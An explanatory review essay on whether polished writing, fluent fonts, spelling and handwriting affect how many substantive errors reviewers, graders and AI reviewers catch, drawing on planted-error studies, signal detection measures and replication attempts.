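# Does surface polish make reviewers miss errors?

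## What counts as surface polish, and how are missed errors measured?

Surface polish is the set of features in a draft that can change while its claims and logic stay the same: spelling, grammar, formatting, tone and, in software, code style. Journal referees, editors, managers and programmers who approve a colleague's code all see these features first. They can judge spelling at a glance, but checking whether a calculation is right or a trial had a proper comparison group can take an afternoon. This gives us reason to suspect that reviewers let the quick judgement stand in for the slow one. AI writing tools have made the suspicion more pressing because they turn rough notes into clean prose in seconds, so a tidy draft is now weaker evidence that somebody spent time on it.

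What reviewers might miss is a substantive error: a mistake in facts, reasoning, design or program behaviour, or a missing element that the work needs. Take a short hospital report, invented for illustration, as someone might type it in a hurry:

> tried the new triage form on 2 wards for 6 wks. waits went from 50 min to 40 so thats a 25% drop. staff mostly liked it. shoud go to all wards in spring

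And the same report after a clean-up:

> We piloted the new triage form on two wards for six weeks. Waiting times fell from 50 to 40 minutes, a reduction of 25%. Most staff liked the form. We recommend extending it to all wards in the spring.

Both versions give the fall from 50 to 40 as 25%, when it is 20%. Neither reports waiting times on the wards that kept the old form, so a quiet month could explain the whole improvement. That omission is also a substantive error, but there are no wrong words on the page for a reviewer to point to.

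Tone is the hardest part of surface polish to separate from substance. Researchers use "assertiveness" to mean how confident and authoritative a text sounds, regardless of its accuracy. Changing "shoud go to all wards" to "we recommend" makes the report sound more official without altering the advice. But deleting a "probably" that the evidence called for introduces an error, because it makes the claim stronger than the evidence supports.

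### Why a rating does not count errors

A manager might give the polished ward report 8 out of 10 and the rough one 5. Those scores don't show whether the manager noticed the mistaken 25%. The manager may have spotted it in both versions and thought it trivial, or missed it in both and marked the rough one down for its typing.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how loosely a text's overall score is connected to the errors marked in it. One group of paid raters gave 900 texts, most of them by language models, an overall score from 1 to 5. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to do the task lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The estimate includes only the factual errors that the second group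 noticed, so it leaves out any that both groups missed.

Scores and error-finding can move in opposite directions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two AI models review 165 submissions to a machine learning conference, after planting 145 errors in 55 of them. When the models received the figures as well as the text, their scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of ten for one model and 0.1 to 0.2 for the other, but the odds of catching an error were about one and a half times higher without the figures. A study that recorded only scores would have missed this difference in error-finding. The experiment is only an indirect test of how polish affects human reviewers, because figures also carry information and the reviewers were AI models.

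Psychologists have two ideas about how surface polish might affect judgements of substance. The first is the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality, such as neatness, influences the judgement of another, such as accuracy. Hosking's team found a negative halo effect when they included answers to a different question as an attention check. Raters correctly marked these answers as off-topic, but also rated them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. The second idea is processing fluency, which means how easy a text feels to read and understand. People tend to judge what they process easily more favourably, and to find it truer, even when the ease has nothing to do with the content.

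### Catching errors and raising false alarms

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers need to know how many there were, so they usually insert substantive errors on purpose. These are called planted errors. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that reviewers report. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a typical case. A journal took three published reports of clinical trials, removed anything that identified the authors, added nine major errors and asked 607 peer reviewers to take part. On average they found 2.6 of the nine, a detection rate of 29%.

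A reviewer who objects to every sentence will have a perfect detection rate, so a study also needs to count false alarms, which are reports of an error where there is none. Many studies do this poorly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI set-ups. The best caught 71 errors and wrote 512 comments, while the worst caught 30 and wrote 125. Set-ups that commented more generally caught more. Nobody knows how many of the 512 comments were wrong, because the original papers had flaws of their own that Litvak did not assess.

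The term "false positive" also has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Litvak uses it for a false alarm, as most statisticians would, while some papers on AI use it for cases where a reviewer accepts a wrong output. "False approval rate" is a clearer name for the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. When reviewers can only accept or reject, this rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

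### Sharper, or only more suspicious

If an experiment finds that reviewers catch more errors in rough drafts, the roughness may have made them read more closely and so become better at telling errors from correct passages. Or it may have given them a lower opinion of the draft, so that they object to more of everything, including some real errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, offers a way to distinguish these explanations.

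Suppose a reviewer feels some amount of doubt about each passage and objects when it passes a threshold. Flawed passages raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, so a correct figure that looks odd can raise more doubt than a wrong one that reads smoothly. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. Closer reading increases d′. Suspicion lowers the threshold, so the reviewer flags more passages, both flawed and sound.

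*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when AI models decide to act, gives the standard formulas. They assume that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The false alarm rate is the share of sound passages that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer with a lower c objects more readily.

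In an invented example, reviewers judge 100 passages, 50 with an error and 50 without. In a polished draft they flag 20 of the flawed passages and 5 of the sound ones, for a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. Since z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. In a rough draft they flag 30 of the flawed passages and 10 of the sound ones, so the rates are 60% and 20%. Since z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. The last row of the table adds a case in which reviewers do become better at telling flawed passages from sound ones.

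| Invented case | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished draft | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Rough draft, reviewers more suspicious | 30 (60%) | 10 (20%) | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Rough draft, reviewers sharper | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) | 1.53 | 0.51 |

A study that counted only the errors caught would find that reviewers caught 50% more errors in each rough draft than in the polished one. But d′ in the middle row is nearly the same as for the polished draft.

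Being more suspicious is well worth it here if the errors matter, because it catches ten more errors for five more false alarms. But half the passages in this example are wrong, which is rare in real work. In a long report with 50 flawed passages among 1,000, the same shift in rates would still catch ten more errors, but it would also raise 95 more false alarms.

The middle row has real counterparts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The auditors could always see the review that exposed the violation, but the accompanying account of how the recommender had checked its choice varied. With no account, they rejected 99% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the right ones. With the most elaborate account, they rejected all of the wrong ones and 60%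 of the right ones. Sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. These figures come from the condition in which the evidence did not name the restaurant it described; adding the names cut false alarms sharply. Three of the models accounted for the effect, and the other two hardly changed. In this experiment, a show of thoroughness made reviewers warier, which is the opposite of the usual worry about polish. However, the auditors caught nearly every error even without an account, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that are hard to see.

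People show the pattern too. The Bad News Game is a browser game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation, and an early evaluation found that players believed false tweets less after playing it. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the test on 353 students and included more true tweets. Belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51, so the players had become more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

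Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, list a few studies in which discrimination did improve, usually slightly. The most striking gain came from a study of 1,002 people in India that used different headlines before and after the game. When Seabrooke's team tested the same headlines on 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them, the gain disappeared. The later headlines in the original study may have been easier.

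Calculating d′ for ordinary reviewing is awkward because it requires a count of the places where a false alarm could have happened. Researchers have that count when reviewers accept or reject whole items or judge a text sentence by sentence. When a referee writes free-form comments, there is no such count, and the best a researcher can do is check each complaint and report how many were wrong.

### Three kinds of experiment

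The ward report is a small example of a fixed-error design, an experiment in which every version of a draft contains the same substantive errors and only the surface differs. If reviewers are randomly assigned a version and those with the rough one catch the 25% more often, the surface must be the reason. Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* uses this design, with the same two flaws in a plain and an AI-polished office proposal, though it does not report false alarms. It is hard to keep the errors fixed while changing the wording. Hosking's team varied assertiveness by having models write new answers in a different tone, which could have changed the true error rate, so they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. A fixed-error design also does not measure how many errors polished drafts contain in practice.

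Other researchers keep the text identical and change only the authorship label, a true or false statement of who or what produced it. Differences between the groups then come from beliefs about the author. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. That looks more like increased suspicion than better judgement. Labels do not always change ratings. In Todasco and Cesare (2026), *Know Your Author*, 254 people read very short stories under a human label, an AI label or no label. They thought the stories labelled human had taken far longer to write, but rated them about the same.

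Few label studies count the errors reviewers find, but Alharbi's does. He gave the same flawed papers prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none, and neither the AI reviewers' scores nor their detection rate changed. Label studies can't show the effect of surface polish, because the surface is identical in every group.

The comparison closest to working life is between AI-written and human-written drafts. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts without knowing who had written them. They saw the AI-written abstracts as closer to ready for submission and were less inclined to change them, although participants with doctorates made substantially more edits to the AI text. Counting edits doesn't show how many errors people found or missed, since someone may leave a sentence alone because it is correct or change one out of taste.

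Missed errors have to be measured as a share of all the errors in a draft, because AI and human drafts contain different errors. Suppose reviewers find four of the ten errors in an AI draft and two of the four in a human draft. They found more errors in the AI draft but caught a smaller share of them, 40% compared with 50%. Calculating these shares requires a full list of errors, established independently by careful expert checking or, for code, by running tests. Even then, reviewers may miss more of the AI's errors because those errors are harder to see, regardless of the surrounding prose.

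### Seams around planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a text know how many there are to find, but readers may notice where a sentence has been replaced. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to plant 1,164 contradictions in 257 machine learning papers, then asked human raters to look at 50 of them. The raters judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Some insertions also make claims that authors would not normally make about their own work. One paper presents a new, training-free way to protect an image-recognition model, but according to the altered passage, the method needs extensive training and offers nothing novel.

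Teo's team think such seams make planted errors easier to find than natural ones. They report that every review system they tested did worse on real mistakes, taken from papers whose authors had withdrawn them, but their figures contradict this for two rival systems. Their own system found 41% of the planted contradictions and 26% of the real errors. Under the same lenient scoring of the real errors, one rival found 6.5% of the planted contradictions and 13.7% of the real errors, and the other found 6.0% and 18.5%. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the seams.

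A clumsy join where an error was inserted is easier to notice in smooth prose than in a clumsy draft. Experimenters who plant errors in finished, polished text could therefore make polish look harmless. They can avoid this by planting the error first, polishing the text, and then checking that the error survived. This order is also closer to what happens when a person gives faulty notes to an AI tool.

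A planted error may also be impossible to find. Alharbi criticizes studies for seldom establishing that their planted errors can be detected, and he kept the contradicting evidence in each paper so that a careful reader could find the error. Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the AI models caught nearly all of them, so he deleted text instead. All seven of the errors that no system caught were deletions, including the removal of a paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions. A deletion may leave no sign that anything is missing, and then it is debatable whether a reviewer who doesn't ask for the missing sentence has missed an error. Litvak also drew his errors evenly from a list of categories, but how often each kind occurs in real papers is unknown.

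## Does text that is easy to read get less checking?

Clean prose is easier to read than rough prose, and readers may check text less carefully when it is easy to read. Psychologists have mostly tested this idea by changing the font, which can make text harder to read without changing the words. For example, grey script type is harder to read than black Arial.

### From easy reading to less scrutiny

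Song and Schwarz (2008) argue in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that people know familiar material is easier to read than new material, so they infer that text is familiar when it is easy to read. They do this even when the text is easy to read for an irrelevant reason, such as high contrast between type and page.

Readers then treat familiarity as a sign of truth. If a claim seems familiar, they have presumably heard it before, and a claim that many people repeat is probably right. In an earlier experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" when the colour of the type made them easy to read. In another experiment, people were more willing to accept "woes unite foes" than a version that didn't rhyme.

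Finally, Song and Schwarz conjecture that readers give less scrutiny to what already seems true. They had less evidence for this step, but they cite experiments in which people thought less carefully about persuasive messages they had encountered before, or relied more on stereotypes when a description of a person was familiar.

The first two steps alone would raise a reader's opinion of an easy-to-read text without making the reader miss any errors, so missed errors depend on the last step.

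### How a reader notices that something is wrong

Song and Schwarz tested the conjecture with the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson discovered this effect in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, a later study of the effect, reports that their participants fell for such questions 52% of the time, despite knowing the relevant facts and having been told that some questions might be faulty. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that opened with the wrong name, people still fell for 26.5% of them.

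The illusion persists when researchers warn people about faulty questions or ask them to pick out the faulty ones, so it can't be only that people notice the wrong name and politely answer the question the speaker must have meant.

Song and Schwarz prefer a two-stage account from the psychologists Park and Reder. In the first stage, readers compare the rough sense of a sentence with what they know. They go on to the second stage, a careful inspection that may find the wrong word, only if they notice a possible mismatch. Moses gets through the first stage because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure to whom God gave commands involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error.

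Fluency could matter at the first stage. If an easy font makes a sentence feel more familiar, readers are less likely to flag it for careful inspection. A hard-to-read font should therefore help people notice the Moses error.

### The Moses experiments

In the first experiment, 17 students read two questions in black Arial and 15 read them in grey Brush Script. Ten other students had rated how easy each font was to read on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave Arial 6.8 and Brush Script 4.2. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told students to write "can't say" for those. The first question, which had a correct answer, asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the Moses question. A second experiment, with 60 students, replaced the Moses question with one that asked what swallowed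 Joshua in the biblical story, which is actually about Jonah.

| Answers | Exp. 1, clear font | Exp. 1, hard font | Exp. 2, clear font | Exp. 2, hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty question: fell for it | 88% | 53% | 47% | 23% |
| Faulty question: "can't say" (correct) | 6% | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Faulty question: "don't know" | 6% | 7% | 30% | 37% |
| Sound question: "Switzerland" (correct) | 88% | 53% | 63% | 50% |
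| Sound question: another country | 6% | 27% | 17% | 13% |
| Sound question: "don't know" | 6% | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| Correct answers, both questions together | 16 of 34 (47%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 26 of 60 (43%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |

The hard-to-read font cut the share of students who fell for the faulty question from 88% to 53% in the first experiment and from 47% to 23% in the second. It also cut the share who answered the sound question correctly, from 88% to 53% in the first experiment and from 63% to 50% in the second, though this last drop was small enough to be due to chance.

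It is unclear whether the hard font made students better at detecting the error (sensitivity) or just more doubtful in general (criterion). Nobody in either experiment answered "can't say" to the Switzerland question, so the hard font raised no false alarms in the strict sense, which could mean that students became better at detecting the error. But each student saw only one sound question, and it was easy, which left little room for false alarms. Students showed doubt in other ways, by writing "don't know" or naming the wrong country.

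Song and Schwarz conclude that the hard font made students less willing to go with the first answer that came to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right. They use the Switzerland results to argue that a hard font doesn't just make people pay more attention, because extra attention should not make anyone worse at an easy question. Carelessness doesn't explain the results well either, because students who were guessing would presumably have sometimes written "can't say" to the question that had no error.

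The last row of the table totals the counts that Song and Schwarz report, and it shows no overall gain in accuracy from the hard font. Readers of the hard font gave more correct answers to one question but fewer to the other. In a typical draft, where most sentences are sound, the same effect would do more harm than good.

### Repeating the Moses question

*Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports an online repeat of the first experiment by a class at the University of California, San Diego. The class registered its plan in advance, recruited 52 people and got a similar result. Of those who saw the clear font, 92% (23 of 25) answered "two", compared with 69% (18 of 26) of those who saw Brush Script. If the font made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time (p = .04).

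This is weak support. The study used only one faulty question. Participants also answered the Switzerland question, but the write-up doesn't give the results, so we can't tell whether the hard font hurt correct answers again. The team also adjusted its rules after collecting the data, partly to exclude one person who didn't know that the ark was Noah's. Their published code removes this person from the group total but not from the count of "two" answers. If the person saw the clear font and answered "two", the true figure is 22 of 25, and the p-value rises to about .10. Even on the published counts, Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small samples, gives a p-value of about .075.

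A test with ten times as many people found almost no effect. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston. In the normal font 69% answered "two", compared with 66% in the hard-to-read font. The share who answered "0", which is not wrong, was 17% in the normal font and 16% in the hard-to-read one.

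Unlike Song and Schwarz, Meyer's team did not warn people that some questions might be faulty. That could matter, because a hard-to-read font may help only people who are already looking for errors, as reviewers are. The San Diego class study did include the warning, but its sample was too small to settle the question.

### Maths problems with a tempting wrong answer

Meyer's team was mainly interested in a more famous finding from 2007, when Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three maths problems that each invite a wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, and those who read them in small, pale italics solved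 2.45. Alter's team believed people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problem, and so thought harder.

Meyer's team pooled this study with 16 attempts to replicate it. The 3,657 people who saw a normal font solved 1.43 problems on average, and the 3,710 who saw a hard one solved 1.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved with the hard font to 0.05 more, so any real benefit must be tiny. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant improvement with the hard font. One online study supplied about 70% of the participants, but the result didn't depend on it. In the laboratory studies people did slightly worse with the hard font (1.37 against 1.46), and in the pen-and-paper studies the averages were nearly equal (1.75 against 1.73).

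The original result seems to have been a fluke of sampling. The hard font's entire advantage came from one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the hard font solved and only 4 of the 20 with the clear one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the clear-font group had solved it too, the p-value would have been .36 instead of .03.

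Alter and Oppenheimer replied to an earlier failed replication by suggesting that hard-to-read fonts help only people who are able to benefit from further thought. This is a reasonable objection, since a font can't help someone who lacks the ability to solve the problem. Meyer's team tested the suggestion in several ways and found no support for it. Hard-to-read fonts didn't help Yale students or people with high scores on an intelligence test. The most direct test used 2,145 people who could solve all three problems once told that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one.

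People did take slightly longer over the hard font, about 53 seconds against 50. So a longer reading time doesn't show that someone has thought harder about the content. This applies to any experiment that times its readers, as Atlassian's did.

Results on other reasoning tasks are much the same. Alter's team had also reported that hard-to-read fonts helped people judge whether logical arguments were valid. Meyer's team counted one later attempt that reproduced this and four that did not. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, also found no effect. Meyer's team did reproduce a finding that hard-to-read fonts make people slightly less likely to bet on the favourite in a football game. Over more than 12,000 bets, people chose the favourite 60.0% of the time with a hard-to-read font and 61.5%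 with an easy one, but the difference disappeared when the team asked the question in a different way.

Collins wrote because people still give the advice. He quotes a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article recommending that AI transcription tools display words in a harder-to-read font so that people find and correct more errors. He traces the claim to Alter's 2007 paper, which by then had 1,442 citations, compared with 349 and 139 for the two papers that reported failed replications. The advice would be a stretch even if the Princeton result had held up, because the students weren't looking for errors in a transcript.

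### When readers blame the font

Some experiments have found that hard-to-read fonts change people's judgements, though not always for the better. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, studied people's tendency to prefer a safe option when a problem describes lives saved, but a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. Their first two experiments, with 158 and 271 people, found no reliable effect of the font. In a third, preregistered experiment with 732 people, the gap in choices between the two descriptions was 32 percentage points in the clear font and 20 in the hard one (one-sided p = .044). When they pooled the three experiments, the effect of the font was no longer significant.

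Only the second experiment's instructions mentioned that the font might be hard to read. In that experiment, the gap for the scenario that all three experiments shared was larger in the hard font (28 points against 8). Song and Schwarz had predicted that such a warning would remove the effect of a hard font, because difficulty makes readers suspicious of the content only until they attribute it to the font. Korn's team found statistical support for this explanation, but only in an analysis they ran afterwards. If it is right, hard fonts would be of little use to reviewers, who would know that a report in grey Brush Script is hard to read because of its font.

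A hard font can also make people think less. Across six experiments in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025), people who struggled to read product descriptions relied more on shortcuts such as a well-known brand. In one, 601 people could choose between a blender with better features and one with a better-known name. The hard font raised the share who took the better-known name from 24% to 35%. In another, it raised the share who said they would buy a recommended toaster with worse features from 20% to 40%. But when the researchers asked a different group which toaster had the better features, a question with a right answer, the share who wrongly picked the recommended one rose only from 10% to 16%, which could be chance.

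Finding errors is closer to that last task, because an error is either there or it isn't, but deciding whether to approve a draft is closer to shopping, where "good enough" will do. A reviewer who tires of a difficult text while making that decision might rely on the author's reputation instead.

Some results favour the idea that easy-to-read text gets less checking. Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, found that people who read in a hard-to-read font were less inclined to see a causal link between two unrelated things. It is unclear whether this finding will hold up, given the record of similar findings.

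### Looking for mistakes in longer texts

Most of the research on texts longer than a line or two is about learning. *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018) combined 25 articles covering 3,135 participants. People spent about half a standard deviation longer on hard-to-read material and thought they had learned less from it. But they remembered about as much (a difference of −0.01 standard deviations) and were no better at applying what they had read (0.03). In one experiment, *The effect of disfluency on mind wandering during text comprehension*, people's minds wandered less when they read texts of about 1,490 words in a hard-to-read font, but they understood the texts no better.

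The evidence closest to reviewing comes from proofreading. Black and Watts (1993), in *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces*, gave 42 students a 9,000-word text with 120 planted spelling mistakes and 40 other errors, such as repeated or missing words. One group read it in Courier, which looks typewritten, another in an ordinary book typeface, and a third in the same book typeface with the letters spaced too widely.

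| Version of the text | Spelling mistakes found | Other slips found | False alarms per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriter face | 73% | 67% | 12.2 |
| Book typeface | 73% | 68% | 7.2 |
| Book typeface, badly spaced | 75% | 54% | 5.1 |

The students found nearly the same share of spelling mistakes in every version. They were worst at finding other mistakes when the text was badly spaced, so difficult reading did not make them more careful. In the typewritten text, they marked more things that were not mistakes, such as acceptable punctuation and capitals. Black and Watts suspected that typewriting made the text look like an unfinished draft. They asked twelve other people to read pages in each format and rate how much editing each page needed, from 1 to 7. The typewritten pages averaged 4.7 and the others 3.6.

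Readers' extra doubt about the typewriter version seems to come from what the typeface suggests about the text, not from how hard it is to read. The badly spaced version was probably the hardest to read, and it drew the fewest false alarms. Black and Watts recommend a typewriter face for early drafts because they say it encourages strict checking. Their own figures don't support this recommendation, since the stricter readers found no more of the planted mistakes.

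More recent proofreading studies also give little reason to use a hard-to-read font. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner tested Sans Forgetica, a deliberately awkward typeface, on passages with grammatical errors and wrong words. Nebel (2022) reports in *When Revising, Read Out Loud* that in the second of their two experiments, people caught far more errors when they read aloud than when they read silently or in Sans Forgetica, but afterwards rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally effective. In *The impact of font on typo detection*, a hard-to-read font slowed people down without changing their overall accuracy, and made them worse at spotting swapped letters.

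Making text easier to see can help people catch errors. In *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) describe the body of research on text features as very small and find little evidence that font choice matters. Type size does seem to matter. In one study they cover, 165 German speakers had 50 seconds for each 250-word text, and they caught more errors as the type grew from 8 to 14 points. They also read more words in that time, which may fully explain the improvement.

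Nearly all of these errors are mistakes in spelling or grammar, which readers can often spot without following the argument. *Effects of speech on proofreading* (Halin, Marsh and colleagues, 2014) is an exception because it also included errors of meaning, which a reader can find only by understanding the passage and remembering what came before. Swedish students read passages of about 1,020 words in Times New Roman or in Haettenschweiler, a dense, heavy font, either in silence or while a recording of irrelevant speech played. The speech made students miss more errors of meaning in Times New Roman but not in Haettenschweiler, though spelling errors were harder to detect in Haettenschweiler. The researchers think the unfamiliar font forced students to concentrate, which shielded them from distraction. The study had only about 30 students and needs repeating, but this is at least a plausible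 way for a hard-to-read font to help a reviewer in a noisy office.

### What carries over to reviewing a draft

A font changes how easily readers can make out the letters. An editor or AI tool changes the words, grammar and sentence order, which affects how easily readers can follow the argument. The font studies did not vary that kind of ease. Their mostly null results therefore count against the general claim that any reading difficulty makes people check more carefully, but they can't rule out that fluent writing hides errors. Misspellings also suggest that the author was in a hurry, which grey type does not. The typewriter font in the proofreading experiment comes closest to giving such an impression, and it made readers more critical but not more accurate.

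The Moses question is also an unusual error because the reader already knows the right answer and the mistake is a single name that nearly fits. In the two-stage account, readers notice an error only if something in the sentence clashes with what they know. No reader of the hospital report has the correct percentage in memory, so finding the wrong one means doing the sum. The report's missing comparison doesn't clash with anything readers know either, whatever the font. Reviewers find errors like these by deciding to look for them, and how easy the sentence feels may make little difference. Fluency is more likely to matter for near misses that a reader could recognise, such as the wrong drug from the right family or a well-known finding with the wrong author's name on it.

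## Do spelling mistakes and layout change what graders and peer reviewers catch?

Readers can blame the printer for grey type, but they will probably blame the author for a misspelled word. Researchers have studied how presentation affects marks since at least 1927, when James had teachers mark four average school compositions, two in good handwriting and two in bad. Two months later, James swapped the handwriting and asked for new marks. The legible versions scored nine points higher.

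In *It Is More Than Just the Message*, Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) describe James's experiment and combine the results of 17 papers. In most of these, researchers made copies of a student's essay, usually an average one, with the same content but different handwriting, spelling or grammar. Teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors then marked the copies. In a separate group of studies, researchers typed up handwritten essays without correcting any mistakes.

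### What mistakes cost an essay

The table gives average effects in standard deviations. A negative number means the changed version got a lower mark than the same essay in clean form or, in the last row, in handwritten form.

| Change to the essay | Results combined | Average effect on the mark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor but readable handwriting | 9 | −0.76 | −1.05 to −0.50 |
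| Grammar mistakes | 5 | −0.56 | −0.77 to −0.36 |
| Spelling mistakes | 5 | −0.38 | −0.56 to −0.20 |
| Typed copy of a handwritten essay | 7 | −0.48 | −0.64 to −0.32 |

Spelling mistakes would drop an essay from the middle of a hundred essays to about 35th from the bottom, and grammar mistakes would drop it to about 29th.

The largest spelling experiment is Marshall's from 1967, with 150 teachers. Misspelling one word in twenty lowered the mark by 0.50 standard deviations, and 18 grammar mistakes lowered it by 0.49. Two years later, Marshall and Powers tested the same numbers of mistakes on 70 trainee teachers. Grammar mistakes lowered the mark by a full standard deviation, spelling mistakes by 0.32 and poor handwriting by 0.38.

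More spelling mistakes did not reliably mean a lower mark. The biggest spelling penalty in the review, 0.59, came from an essay with 3% of its words misspelled, while an essay with 13% misspelled received no penalty. Those experiments used different essays and markers, so the comparison is rough. But an experiment outside the review also found no significant differences in marks when 480 teachers graded sixteen versions of one exam essay with zero, six, twelve or eighteen spelling errors. The penalty is probably real, since nearly all the combined results show one, but its size is uncertain.

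In four of the five spelling experiments and three of the five grammar experiments, the graders were marking the content, which was identical in every version. The lower marks they gave therefore look like a halo effect.

The researchers did not plant substantive errors or list the ones already there, so the grades can't show what the graders missed. To learn that, we need studies in which readers mark each error they find.

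### Typed essays and visible mistakes

In the last row of the table, typed pages scored lower than handwritten ones, which is surprising because typed pages look neater. In *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) reported three of the seven typing results and tried to find out why typed pages scored lower.

In one study, different pairs of raters scored handwritten, single-spaced typed and double-spaced typed versions of the same 172 essays by students in grades 4, 8 and 10. The handwritten versions scored higher in every grade. In grade 8, they averaged 16.1 out of 20, while the typed ones averaged about 14. Double spacing, which makes an essay look longer, made no significant difference.

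Russell and Tao then asked two readers to mark every error they saw in 30 of the grade 8 essays. Each reader saw half the essays in handwriting and half in type, so each essay was read once in each form.

| Errors marked per essay | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 4.69 | 8.23 |
| Punctuation | 0.84 | 1.32 |
| Capital letters | 0.22 | 1.26 |
| Awkward transitions | 3.47 | 2.97 |
| Confusing passages | 0.25 | 1.06 |

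The differences in spelling errors and confusing passages remained significant after correcting for five comparisons. The extra spelling errors did not come from the typing, since the researchers had checked the transcripts word by word and a further check of 3,524 words found only three slips. So the readers of the handwritten versions missed many misspellings that were easy to see in the typed ones.

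This is weak evidence about substantive errors. It comes from only two readers, and nobody counted how many errors each essay actually contained, so we can't calculate a detection rate or know how many of the "confusing passages" were false alarms. Still, readers marked more errors in the version that was easier to read, the opposite of what the fluency account in the previous section predicts.

Expectations may explain part of the lower marks. When Russell and Tao interviewed the raters, nearly all the teachers said their own students wrote rough drafts by hand and final drafts on a computer. In hindsight, they thought they had been harsher on the typed essays. By contrast, readers in Black and Watts's proofreading experiment objected more to typewritten text, and Black and Watts suspected this may have been because it looked like an unfinished draft. Whether a neat page makes readers stricter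 or more lenient seems to depend on what they are used to.

In *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (2020), raters gave typed transcripts higher scores than the handwritten originals, for content as well as style. The size of the effect varied with the text's quality, grammar mistakes and genre. The effect may also depend on what raters are used to reading. Typed schoolwork had become more common by then, but nobody has shown that this explains the higher scores.

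### Referees and imperfect English

Scientific referees might be better than teachers at ignoring bad grammar, because they are experts whose job is to judge the research, not the prose. However, many researchers who write in a second language suspect that referees are no better at this.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars in the field to rate the scientific quality of short abstracts on speech and language disorders, as if for a conference. Each of the four abstracts had one version in standard academic English and one with mistakes typical of second-language writers, such as "bilingual child" for "bilingual children" or "development of the tone" for "development of tone". The researchers kept the scientific content identical and tried to make both versions equally understandable.

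Ratings tended to be lower for the non-standard English, but the effects were statistically inconclusive and consistent with either a modest bias or none. The design is cleaner than most in this area because the mistakes changed only grammar, but the study measured ratings and included no planted errors.

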